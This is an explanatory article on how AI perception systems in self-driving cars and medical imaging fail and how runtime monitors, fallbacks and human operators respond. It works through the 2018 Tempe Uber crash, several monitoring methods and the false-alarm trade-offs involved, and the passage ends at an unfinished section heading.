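# Failure handling in AI perception: monitors, fallbacks and human intervention in deployed systems

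## How AI perception fails and what a system can do about it

AI perception uses machine-learned models to turn sensor data into statements about the world. In a self-driving car, the perception module converts camera images, radar echoes and laser measurements into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels. In a hospital, a perception model takes a scan and produces a finding. Other software, or a doctor, then acts on the output.

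AI perception models sometimes make errors that developers cannot rule out beforehand, and failure handling is what a system does about them. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) that a model learns what a pedestrian looks like from examples, without a written specification, so the limits of its competence stay vague. Developers also cannot test the model across its whole operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather or patient groups that its designers had in mind.

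### What goes in and what comes out

In 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then documented the car's software in unusual detail. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars reaching up to 180 metres, and cameras all round the car. Software combined the three kinds of data and gave each object a position, a heading, a speed and one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other.

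The next piece of software used the label to assign the object a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would be expected to continue along the lane. The software combined that goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to generate several possible paths. If one of them crossed the car's own path, the car changed its plan. A wrong label could therefore make the software predict the wrong position for an object two seconds ahead, even when the sensors had its present position right.

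A chest X-ray tool is simpler. It takes in one image and outputs a score for each finding it covers, such as 0.93 for a collapsed lung, and it may outline the suspicious region. Software may then move high-scoring images to the top of the radiologist's queue. If the tool misses a collapsed lung, the image stays in its ordinary place, and nothing in the queue distinguishes it from a healthy one.

### The kinds of failure

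Most perception errors are of six kinds. The system can miss a real object, report a false object where there is nothing, give an object the wrong label, or put it in the wrong position. Its output can also be late, meaning it was right when the sensor took its measurement but no longer is. The sixth kind is lost input, where a sensor stops delivering data and the module works from part of the scene or from an old one.

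These failures have different effects on the road. According to *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), false objects can cause phantom braking, missed objects can leave the car unresponsive to a real hazard, and a wrong label, such as a pedestrian taken for a stationary object, can lead to a manoeuvre that does not fit the situation. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) traces late output to delayed or unsynchronised timestamps, which disrupt sensor fusion, and lost input to crashes in a sensor's driver software or communication interface. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres a second, so a timestamp error of a tenth of a second shifts a stationary object by about two metres relative to the car.

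In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) tested which perception errors do the most damage. They ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic signals, 9,661 of them with an artificial error. They left the sensors and networks alone and corrupted the information on its way from perception to control, so the results do not depend on any one sensor or model. Missed detections, blind regions, phantom objects, latency and angular drift in position all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle without a statistically significant rise in collisions. The study simulated only one intersection, and the ranking may well differ on a motorway. Still, the results suggest that phantom objects are a safety risk and not only a matter of passenger comfort.

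### Silent failures, and why a network can be confident and wrong

Some failures come with an error signal. In the Uber car, a sensor error or a data-recording fault made the automated system disengage and sound an alert. A silent failure is a wrong perception output with no such signal. Silent failures are harder to handle because the output has the same format as a correct one, and often a high confidence score too. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* also uses the term for a crashed driver program that stops sending data, but that case is easier to catch because a timer can flag the missing data.

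The score misleads for a mathematical reason. A typical classifier computes a raw number z for each class it knows and converts these into values that sum to one:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Suppose a network knows only pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles, and a dog on the road produces raw numbers of 6, 1 and 0. The softmax formula gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.99. This score measures how far one known class outscores the others, not whether any of them fits. Training widens that gap on the training images but does not keep it small on images unlike them. Ferreira and colleagues also use a dog as an example. Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes, has no dog category, so a network trained on it cannot label a dog correctly.

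Inputs can also be unfamiliar in other ways. Fog or damaged camera pixels change the image but not the objects in it, and an overturned truck is a known object in a strange pose. An attacker can also alter a scene on purpose, for example by painting lines on a road. But Ferreira and colleagues stress that a model may handle an unfamiliar input well and fail on an ordinary one. The best image classifier they listed for ImageNet, a standard benchmark, got roughly one test image in eleven wrong, even though the test images were of the same sort as its training data.

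### The chain, and the time it has

Dealing with a failure takes up to five steps. The first is to detect that the output is doubtful, usually with a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the output can be trusted. The second is to decide whether the doubt justifies a reaction, since false alarms also cause problems. The system then switches to a fallback, such as a second channel, a lower speed or a stop. It may also call a person, in the vehicle or elsewhere. Later, the developer corrects the model or the design.

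Correction protects the next trip or the next patient. The earlier steps share a single time budget:

t_detect + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

t_harm is the time from the first wrong output to the injury, and t_act includes the time the brakes need to work. If the plan relies on a person, the left-hand side must also include the time they take to look, understand and respond.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts in camera frames how long a system has to respond to a stopped car ahead. A tracker keeps known objects in memory between frames, so one missed detection does no harm. After nine misses in a row the tracker loses the car, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, a rate assumed for illustration, a monitor that reacts when the tracker loses the car leaves half a second to avoid the crash. A monitor that reacts to the third miss leaves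 more than twice as long but raises more false alarms.

A hospital usually has more time. For a collapsed lung, an alert that reaches a radiologist in ten minutes may be early enough, but it may be too late if the patient has already gone home.

### Stopping, doing less, or carrying on

Engineers sort responses to a failure into three types. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state, usually a stop. A fail-degraded system keeps working but does less, for instance by driving more slowly. A fail-operational system keeps working normally because a backup takes over.

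These are the common meanings, but usage is loose. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found many papers on automated driving that used the terms without defining them. Among the terms that were defined, "fail-operational" was the most troublesome. Some authors require full function to continue, while others accept a core function that lasts just long enough to reach a safe state. A claim that a car is fail-operational could thus mean that it will finish the journey, or that it can still steer itself to the hard shoulder.

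Stolte and colleagues, citing the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, also note that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, here the car, and not of the computer. Many components are "fail-silent", meaning that they send nothing when they fail. This is useful in a camera with a backup but dangerous in the only computer steering a car at 60 mph. For vehicles, the technical report ISO/TR 4804 accordingly ties fail-safe to reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop, that reduces crash risk when the trip cannot continue. In the X-ray example, returning no result is safe only as long as radiologists still read the whole queue in good time.

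### Who has to respond

The levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International specify who must step in when a system fails. They are often read more broadly, as a scale of how clever a car is.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The driver must be ready to take over at any time, "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, and so has to catch any silent failure. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns the complete driving task to the automated system from Level 3 up. At Level 3 the driver becomes a "fallback-ready user" who has to respond when the system issues a takeover request, according to the role table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. At Level 4 the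 system must manage even if nobody responds, according to the older SAE wording in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. Level 5 extends this to all roads and conditions a human driver could handle. The border between Levels 3 and 4 is a little blurred because the 2021 revision allows some automated fallback at Level 3, as Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* notes.

A prototype can be tested at a different level of automation from the one it is intended for. The NTSB judged that Uber intended its system for Level 4, but during testing the company gave a person in the driver's seat the Level 2 job of watching the road and catching the system's mistakes.

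### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m., that car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph on a lit, dry road in Tempe, Arizona. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's final accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
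|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static; no tracking history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static; the new label resets the history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static; history reset again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
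| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency, and a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's lane; alert sounds, plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

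The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software did not label her consistently. The failure was silent because the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history that showed her walking steadily across the road and treated her as a new object. The label "other" also did harm, because the software assumed that unknown objects were stationary. The design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although ATG's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had encountered such pedestrians. A runtime monitor could treat repeated label changes as a warning, but the NTSB describes no component that did so.

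When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds remained, and a programmed delay took up one of them. ATG had set a one-second "action suppression" for any situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking force to build up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system held back the brakes while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. ATG added the delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently for things that were not there. No alert sounded when the suppression began. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. Even without the delay, braking within these limits would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², slightly longer than the time left.

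The Volvo had a second safeguard, its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but ATG disabled it in self-driving mode because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the system might have avoided fewer collisions in practice. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, a standard XC90 also avoided the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it.

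The operator was the only remaining safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down about six seconds before the impact, and looked up again about one second before it. The alert sounded after she looked up, too late to help. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. About nineteen minutes before the crash, the system had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. One routine takeover does not show how fast she could react, but it suggests that she could respond to an alert, and that even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late.

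The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Those factors deserve as much weight as the probable cause. Holding back the brakes and disabling Volvo's system both made the car more dependent on an alert human. Yet about five months before the crash, ATG had gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely reviewed the video from the cameras that faced them. People are poor at watching automation that seldom fails, a familiar problem in research on driver inattention. The safeguards did not fail independently, because several of them depended on the same operator paying attention.

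After the crash, ATG changed its software to keep the tracking history when a label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and brake hard even when braking could only make an impact less severe. It also removed the action suppression. It moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When road testing resumed in December 2018, each car again had two operators, and its top speed was 25 mph. In ATG's own simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time, though the engineers already knew exactly which scenario it would be tested on.

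## Detecting a perception failure while the system is running

During development, engineers find a model's errors by comparing its output with human-made image labels. A car on the road has no such labels, so its runtime monitor has to detect errors from indirect evidence. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four sources of this evidence: redundant data such as a second sensor's readings, general knowledge such as the laws of physics, the model's earlier outputs, and the activity inside the neural network.

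The pedestrian's changing label in the Tempe crash was evidence of this kind. But a monitor that reacted to label changes might also have flagged harmless objects whose labels kept changing. Every kind of monitor raises some false alarms and cannot detect some errors.

### Sensor health and image quality

The simplest monitors check the sensor data before the model processes it. Some compare each image with statistics from normal operation, such as the camera's usual noise and brightness. According to Ferreira and colleagues, these checks detect sensor defects and changes in light or weather well, and researchers have used them to find water droplets in driving images. A clinic can use a similar check to reject a blurred scan. But these statistics contain little information about what is in the scene, so a sharp, well-lit image of an overturned truck would pass the check.

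Autoencoders can detect subtler changes. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on normal images, so it tends to rebuild unusual ones badly, and a large difference between the original and the copy triggers an alarm. However, the autoencoder and the perception model are separate networks that can learn different features from the same images, so the autoencoder may rebuild an image well even when the perception model gets it wrong.

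The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses a description of the driving conditions to predict whether the perception output is likely to be wrong. The developer first runs the perception model on labelled images and records which outputs were wrong. A learning algorithm then groups the images by conditions such as weather, road type, time of day and contrast. One group might centre on a city street on a clear day, with a contrast value of 0.67. The share of wrong outputs in each group shows where the model is unreliable. On the road, the monitor matches the current conditions to these groups to make its prediction.

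Engineers can read the monitor's rules and update them when they retrain the perception model, because the monitor does not depend on the network's inner workings. However, it cannot distinguish a right output from a wrong one if both occur in the same conditions. In tests on recorded driving data, the monitor improved safety more than competing monitors did while maintaining availability, the share of time in which the system performs its normal function. The result is promising, but the monitor's developers ran the comparison themselves, and the monitor was not controlling a car in traffic.

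### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution input differs from the model's training data. Many detectors measure this difference using features, the numbers that an inner layer of the network computes from an image. The developer records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature over the training images. The z-score of a new image with feature value h is (h − μ)/σ. If the feature follows a normal distribution, about 99.7% of familiar images have a z-score between −3 and 3, so a monitor can flag any image whose z-score is outside that range.

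Checking each feature separately misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how the features vary together:

D(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)]

Here h(x) is the list of features for image x, μ is the list of their means, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly it moves with the others. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image with the values 2 and 2 has a distance of 2.1, while one with the values 2 and −2 has a distance of 8.9, even though each value on its own would pass the z-score check.

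A monitor can use less memory by recording only which neurons are switched on instead of their exact values, although this discards information. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that stores the on-off patterns that the training images produce. It flags a new image if its pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than a set number of neurons.

Feature-based detectors can flag a dog if its features differ enough from those of pedestrians and vehicles, but they miss errors on images whose features look normal. Their performance also depends on which layer the features come from. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance on choosing a layer, because different layers and methods do best on different datasets.

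### Uncertainty estimates

Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the model's output is. The easiest estimate is the highest softmax score, but it is often too high for unfamiliar images. Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and it classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a score of at least 0.95.

Temperature scaling makes the scores less extreme by dividing the raw numbers by a constant T, larger than 1, before applying the softmax formula. For the dog that produced raw numbers of 6, 1 and 0, a T of 3 lowers the "pedestrian" score from 0.99 to 0.76. In the clothing demonstration, a T of 3 and a minimum score of 0.6 filtered out much of the clothing and still accepted the digits. The dog's score of 0.76 would still pass that minimum. Scaling only helps when unfamiliar images produce smaller gaps between the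 raw numbers than familiar ones do, which is not true of all unfamiliar images.

An ensemble runs several networks on the same image and measures how far they disagree. If five networks give "pedestrian" scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.20, the spread is a warning that would be missing if the system ran only one of the first three. Ensembles work best if the networks make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same data may make the same ones. Running several networks also multiplies the computation needed. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular substitute, uses only one network but still runs it several times per image, with different neurons switched off at random each time.

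Ferreira and colleagues concluded that provably accurate uncertainty estimates take too long to compute for real-time use, and that faster approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. They expected rapid progress, so this conclusion may soon be out of date.

Developers can also train a model to give no answer when it is uncertain. Training the prediction and the rejection together can improve both, but developers must then retrain the whole model whenever they change the monitor. A separate monitor is easier to add to an existing model. A different team can also build it, which reduces the risk that the model and the monitor share mistaken assumptions.

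### Plausibility and consistency over time

A consistency monitor checks a series of outputs against rules such as that physical objects do not vanish and reappear or jump across the road. Ferreira and colleagues describe one by Kang and colleagues that looks for objects flickering in and out of successive video frames, and another by Harper and colleagues that turns the rules of the highway code into logical checks. Chen and colleagues' monitor learns from data the usual apparent size of objects in each part of the image and how their labels change from frame to frame.

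Monitors that check whether outputs are consistent across frames catch flickering labels, sudden jumps and impossible sizes. They need several frames, which leaves less time to respond. They also miss steady errors, such as when a detector misses a parked truck in every frame, because the outputs are consistent.

Consistency rules usually refer to objects and positions, so they depend on another model to extract these from the image. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, instead write rules about whole images. A pretrained network converts each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar scenes lie close together. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the monitor computes the distance from the current image to the nearest of them:

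δ(z_t) = min ‖z_t − z_g‖, taken over all reference embeddings z_g

In one example, the reference images show an object that a robot has not yet grasped, and the rule requires every image to stay within a distance of 0.409 of them. The distances at four successive steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the monitor raises an alert at the fourth, when the robot has grasped the object. Rules can also cover sequences, such as "do not drop the object before reaching the box".

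Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on robot manipulation tasks and reported strong agreement with the robots' true states. But the tests mainly show that the method can follow what a robot is doing, which is different from catching perception errors. The pretrained network is also a perception model, and its distances do not always match the distinctions an engineer cares about, so the monitor can fail silently too.

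### Disagreement between sensors

A second sensor can reveal errors that don't show up in the first sensor's data. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor by Zhou and colleagues that checks whether the shapes in a camera-based map of the scene agree with lidar measurements. Ramanagopal and colleagues similarly used a second camera to find missed objects.

Comparing two sensors works well for geometric questions, such as whether an object is present and how far away it is. It helps less with meaning, because lidar may confirm that a sign is there without showing what is on it. It also fails if both sensors miss the same object, and when they disagree, it does not show which one is wrong.

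### Finding the faulty module

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents a way to identify which part of a perception system has failed. It distinguishes fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which establishes what is wrong. The response should depend on the fault, because a car that misplaces a vehicle on the far side of a divided highway is in less danger than one that misses a pedestrian ahead.

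The developer first lists the perception modules, their outputs and the ways each can fail. The developer then defines diagnostic tests, each of which checks a few of these failure modes and either passes or fails. A typical test compares the obstacles found by two sensors. Next, the developer draws a diagnostic graph connecting every test to the failure modes it checks. The graph can also include prior knowledge, for instance that a module processing an out-of-distribution image will produce a faulty output. While the car drives, the monitor collects the test results and searches for the faults that best explain them.

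Take a camera, a lidar and a radar that should all detect the same pedestrian, with a test for each pair. If the monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests, it reaches these conclusions:

| What happens | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Monitor's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All detect her | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |
| Camera misses her | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera |
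| Lidar misses her | Fail | Pass | Fail | Lidar |
| Radar misses her | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar |
| Camera and lidar miss her | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar (wrong) |
| All miss her | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault (wrong) |

The method works for any single fault, but two matching faults make the one working sensor look faulty. Antonante and colleagues use a result from the theory of fault diagnosis to calculate how many simultaneous faults can be identified with certainty from a graph. This number cannot exceed (N − 1)/2, where N is the number of failure modes, so three sensors with one failure mode each allow at most one fault to be identified. The guarantee holds only if a test always fails when exactly one of the two sensors it compares is faulty.

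Because real tests are unreliable, the paper also gives a probabilistic version. Each test has a probability d of detecting an active failure mode and a probability a of a false alarm for an inactive one. The probability that the test passes is the product of (1 − d) for each active failure mode it checks and (1 − a) for each inactive one.

Suppose each sensor has a 5% chance of being faulty, d is 0.9 and a is 0.05. If both tests involving the camera fail and the third passes, there is an 81% probability that the camera is faulty and an 18% probability that nothing is wrong. If only the camera–lidar test fails, the probability that nothing is wrong rises to 91%, so the monitor would treat the failed test as a false alarm.

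The formula works badly for shared errors. With the same numbers, it gives a test a 9.5% chance of passing if one sensor is faulty and a 1% chance if both are. But when both sensors miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree and the test passes.

### Experiments with the diagnostic graph

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. The simulated car had a lidar, a camera and a radar, plus a module that fused their results. The monitors checked the outputs from the three sensors and the fusion module for missed or false obstacles, position errors of more than 2.5 metres and wrong labels. They compared every pair of outputs for each type of error, running 18 tests every 0.3 seconds.

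The ten scenarios, set at different times of day and in different weather, included an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck and two turkeys walking onto the road. They yielded 1,650 sets of test results, and the researchers reserved 165 of these for the final evaluation.

The best version for identifying faults was a factor graph, which uses the probabilities to find the most likely faults. It correctly classified 93.30% of failure modes as active or inactive. A simple rule that treated every failure mode covered by a failed test as active scored 84.85%. Another simple rule, which always attributed a disagreement to the less reliable sensor in a fixed ranking, scored 92.39%, less than one percentage point below the factor graph. The paper's text gives the factor graph's overall accuracy as 96.72%, but according to its table that figure covers only the outputs,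 not the modules.

Accuracy also overstates how well the monitor detects faults, because it counts every failure mode correctly reported as absent. In the paper, the factor graph had a precision of 85.22% and a recall of 67.12%, so about one in seven of the faults it reported was not real, and it missed about a third of the real faults.

The simple rules were better at detecting faults, correctly judging whether any fault was present in 89.09% of cases, compared with 76.67% for the factor graph. They raise an alarm as soon as one test fails, whereas the factor graph may conclude that there is no fault when only one test fails. A car could therefore use a simple rule to raise the alarm and the factor graph to find the cause. The graph would be fast enough for this, since it took about 0.8 milliseconds on average to process one set of results.

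In another scenario, a deer crossed the road ahead of the car. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the camera–radar test failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 metres a second, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten runs with different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

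However, the alarm stopped as the car approached and the deer moved from the radar's field of view into the lidar's. The lidar and the camera both missed the deer, so their outputs agreed and the monitor reported no fault until the radar detected it again. The researchers suggest that the test could use the earlier detection, since the deer is unlikely to have disappeared. A system that cancels its response as soon as an alarm stops would have cancelled it here while the deer was still there.

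The results are encouraging for a car moving at about 19 mph in a simulator, but they do not show how often the monitor would raise false alarms over thousands of miles of ordinary traffic.

### The dispute over out-of-distribution detection

Much of the research on monitors concerns out-of-distribution detection. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong target, because a monitor is meant to catch wrong outputs and an unfamiliar input does not always produce one. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct. An ideal monitor would accept every input in this scope and reject all others.

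An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from the training data, whether or not the model handles them correctly. It therefore rejects some unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, which reduces availability, and accepts some familiar inputs that the model gets wrong, which reduces safety.

It is hard to decide when an image is unfamiliar enough to reject, because nothing in the images themselves sets the threshold. In one example, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and finally 37.9% as researchers gradually brightened a set of test photographs. A detector that rejected every photograph at the first brighter level, where accuracy was 80.4%, would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one it caught.

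Guérin and colleagues then measured how much a perfect detector would help. They used three standard image collections, two of small photographs and one of house numbers, and combined each with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of these sets contained new kinds of object, three contained ordinary images with changes such as blur, and three contained deliberate attacks. Testing two networks on each combination gave 54 test cases. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that never made a mistake.

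Even this detector missed many of the networks' errors. In at least half of the cases with new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. It missed more errors in the cases with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

The 7% figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. The network that was right on 93.7% of ordinary photographs would make 10,630 errors on a test of 10,000 ordinary photographs and 10,000 pictures of unknown objects. A perfect detector of unknown objects would catch 10,000 of those errors, or 94%. With 100 pictures of unknown objects instead, it would catch 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. Unknown objects are probably rare on most car journeys, so the benchmark may make the detector look much more useful than it would be on the road.

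Monitors also rank differently depending on whether they are judged on finding unfamiliar images or on finding errors. Guérin and colleagues found this when they compared six real monitors in the same 54 cases. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which flags images whose features fall outside the range of the training images, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who wants to catch errors could therefore easily pick the wrong monitor by relying on out-of-distribution scores.

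There is still a good case for using these detectors. A model cannot correctly label an object that fits none of the categories it has learned, so rejecting the output is always right. The detectors also need no examples of past failures, which are scarce for rare events. A rising share of unfamiliar images can show that a vehicle has left its operational design domain, even if no single image proves it. Ferreira and colleagues, a group that includes all four members of Guérin's team, still recommend testing monitors against every kind of unfamiliar input that a safety analysis identifies.

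The dispute is therefore mainly about how to evaluate monitors. The same algorithm can serve either purpose, and researchers can usually use their existing datasets to measure how well it finds errors. Guérin and colleagues are right that monitors should be judged by this measure. However, their experiments covered only image classification, and the gap may differ in size for systems that locate objects in traffic.

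### Estimates of collision risk

Even a monitor that caught every wrong output would raise unnecessary alarms, because many errors are harmless. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian who is crossing the road with mistaking a tree for a street lamp. A risk monitor uses the car's speed and the positions and movements of nearby objects to estimate whether an error could cause a collision.

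The simplest way to judge how urgent a doubt about an obstacle is compares the distance to the obstacle with the vehicle's braking distance, which is v²/(2b) for a speed v and a braking rate b. At 20 metres a second and a braking rate of 6 m/s², a car needs about 33 metres, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. Doubt about an object 30 metres ahead is therefore urgent, but at 150 metres the system has time to check again.

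A laser scanner and this formula may be enough for an industrial robot, because the robot can stop for anything in its way. A car that stopped for every object would hardly move, so it has to distinguish pedestrians from moving vehicles. To do that, it relies on the same perception model that the monitor is supposed to check. If the model misses a pedestrian completely, a risk estimate based on the model's list of objects will not include that pedestrian.

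Research on this family is less advanced. Dreossi and colleagues showed that errors in an obstacle detector are dangerous only at certain combinations of speed and distance, and Salay and colleagues developed a way to rate how serious it is to confuse one class with another. Ferreira and colleagues describe both as design analyses that could lead to better monitors, but found no one who had yet used them that way. Antonante and colleagues left a measure of risk to future work. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* moves toward such a measure by accepting only driving conditions in which errors lead to hazards at a tolerable rate, though its limits apply to whole groups of situations rather than to a particular object on a particular road.

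### How far to trust the test results

Monitors often perform worse in independent tests than in the papers that introduced them. Ferreira and colleagues report that several methods with good published scores gave unsatisfactory results on their 2021 benchmark, and they decline to name a best family of methods. Across the 54 cases, a simple version of the Outside-the-Box monitor caught 75% of the networks' errors on average, and 68% of its alarms were correct. Guérin and colleagues raised the share of errors caught to 77%, with almost no loss of precision, by removing from the monitor's reference data the training images that the network itself got wrong. The change is easy to make, but the monitor still missed nearly a quarter of the errors.

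A false-alarm rate that is acceptable in a benchmark can be too high on the road. A common benchmark measures how many bad inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of the good ones. At ten frames a second, such a monitor would wrongly reject a good frame every two seconds on average. A car can't brake each time, so the system has to wait for several alarms in a row or combine several monitors. The benchmark doesn't measure how well either approach would work.

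A better test of a monitor runs the same driving scenario with and without it and counts the accidents avoided and the unnecessary interventions. Stocco and colleagues did this in a simulator. Haq and colleagues found that simulator tests can reveal safety violations that tests on stored images miss, because each error changes what the car does next and therefore what its cameras record.

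## Deciding when an alarm should trigger a fallback

Most monitors produce a score, such as the distance between the current image and the training images. The simplest way to use the score is to raise an alarm whenever it exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. If correct and incorrect outputs sometimes get the same score, no threshold can separate them completely.

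### From a score to an action

A persistence rule makes the system wait for several alarms in a row before it responds, so that a car doesn't brake at every false alarm. For a monitor that raises a false alarm every two seconds, like the one in the benchmark example, requiring three in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 14 minutes if they occurred at random. In practice they cluster, because low sun that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next, so the improvement is smaller.

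Waiting also delays the fallback. Two extra frames take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph covers four metres. Uber's one-second hold on braking was a harmful version of the same idea.

The system also needs a rule for leaving the fallback. With a single threshold of 0.8, scores of 0.78, 0.83, 0.79, 0.82 and 0.76 in five successive frames would make the car switch into or out of the fallback four times in half a second. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback. The car might enter it at 0.8 and leave only after the score has stayed below 0.5 for two seconds. Such a delay could have kept the fallback active in Antonante and colleagues' simulation, where the alarm stopped while the deer was still on the road. But the delay also makes each false alarm last longer.

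The response can also vary with the danger. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that stops for a pedestrian but only slows slightly for a moving vehicle. A system could respond to a monitor's alarm in the same way, reducing speed when uncertainty is mild and triggering the brakes when there is strong uncertainty about something directly ahead. Slowing from 20 to 15 metres a second shortens the braking distance by about 44%, which gives the system more time to check whether the uncertainty persists.

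### When failures are rare

Suppose a car has 1,000,000 encounters with other road users, and its perception module makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000. Its monitor catches 90% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the sound outputs. These figures look good, but they lead to the following results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous error | 90 | 10 |
| Sound output | 9,999 | 989,901 |

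Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Suppose the car stops at every alarm, and a stop always prevents the harm from a caught error. Let H be the probability that an uncaught error causes harm, and h the probability that a needless stop does. The monitor then prevents 90H cases of harm and causes 9,999h, so it reduces harm only if:

H / h > 9,999 / 90 ≈ 111

An uncaught error must therefore be at least 111 times as likely to cause harm as a needless stop. If an uncaught error typically kills a pedestrian and a needless stop dents a bumper, the comparison must also account for severity.

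More generally, for an error rate r, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the ratio must exceed:

(1 − r)f / (rd)

Catching every error would lower the ratio required to justify the monitor's stops only from 111 to 100, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would lower it to 11. A better perception model raises the required ratio. If the model made only one dangerous error in 100,000 encounters, the ratio for the same monitor would be 1,111.

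A gentler response can help as much as a better monitor. If slowing down prevented only half the harm from caught errors but carried a twentieth of the risk of a stop, the required ratio would again be 11. The actual ratio depends on where the vehicle is. Missing a pedestrian on a quiet street is probably far more than 111 times as dangerous as stopping there needlessly, but this is less clear on a motorway with a truck close behind.

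### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

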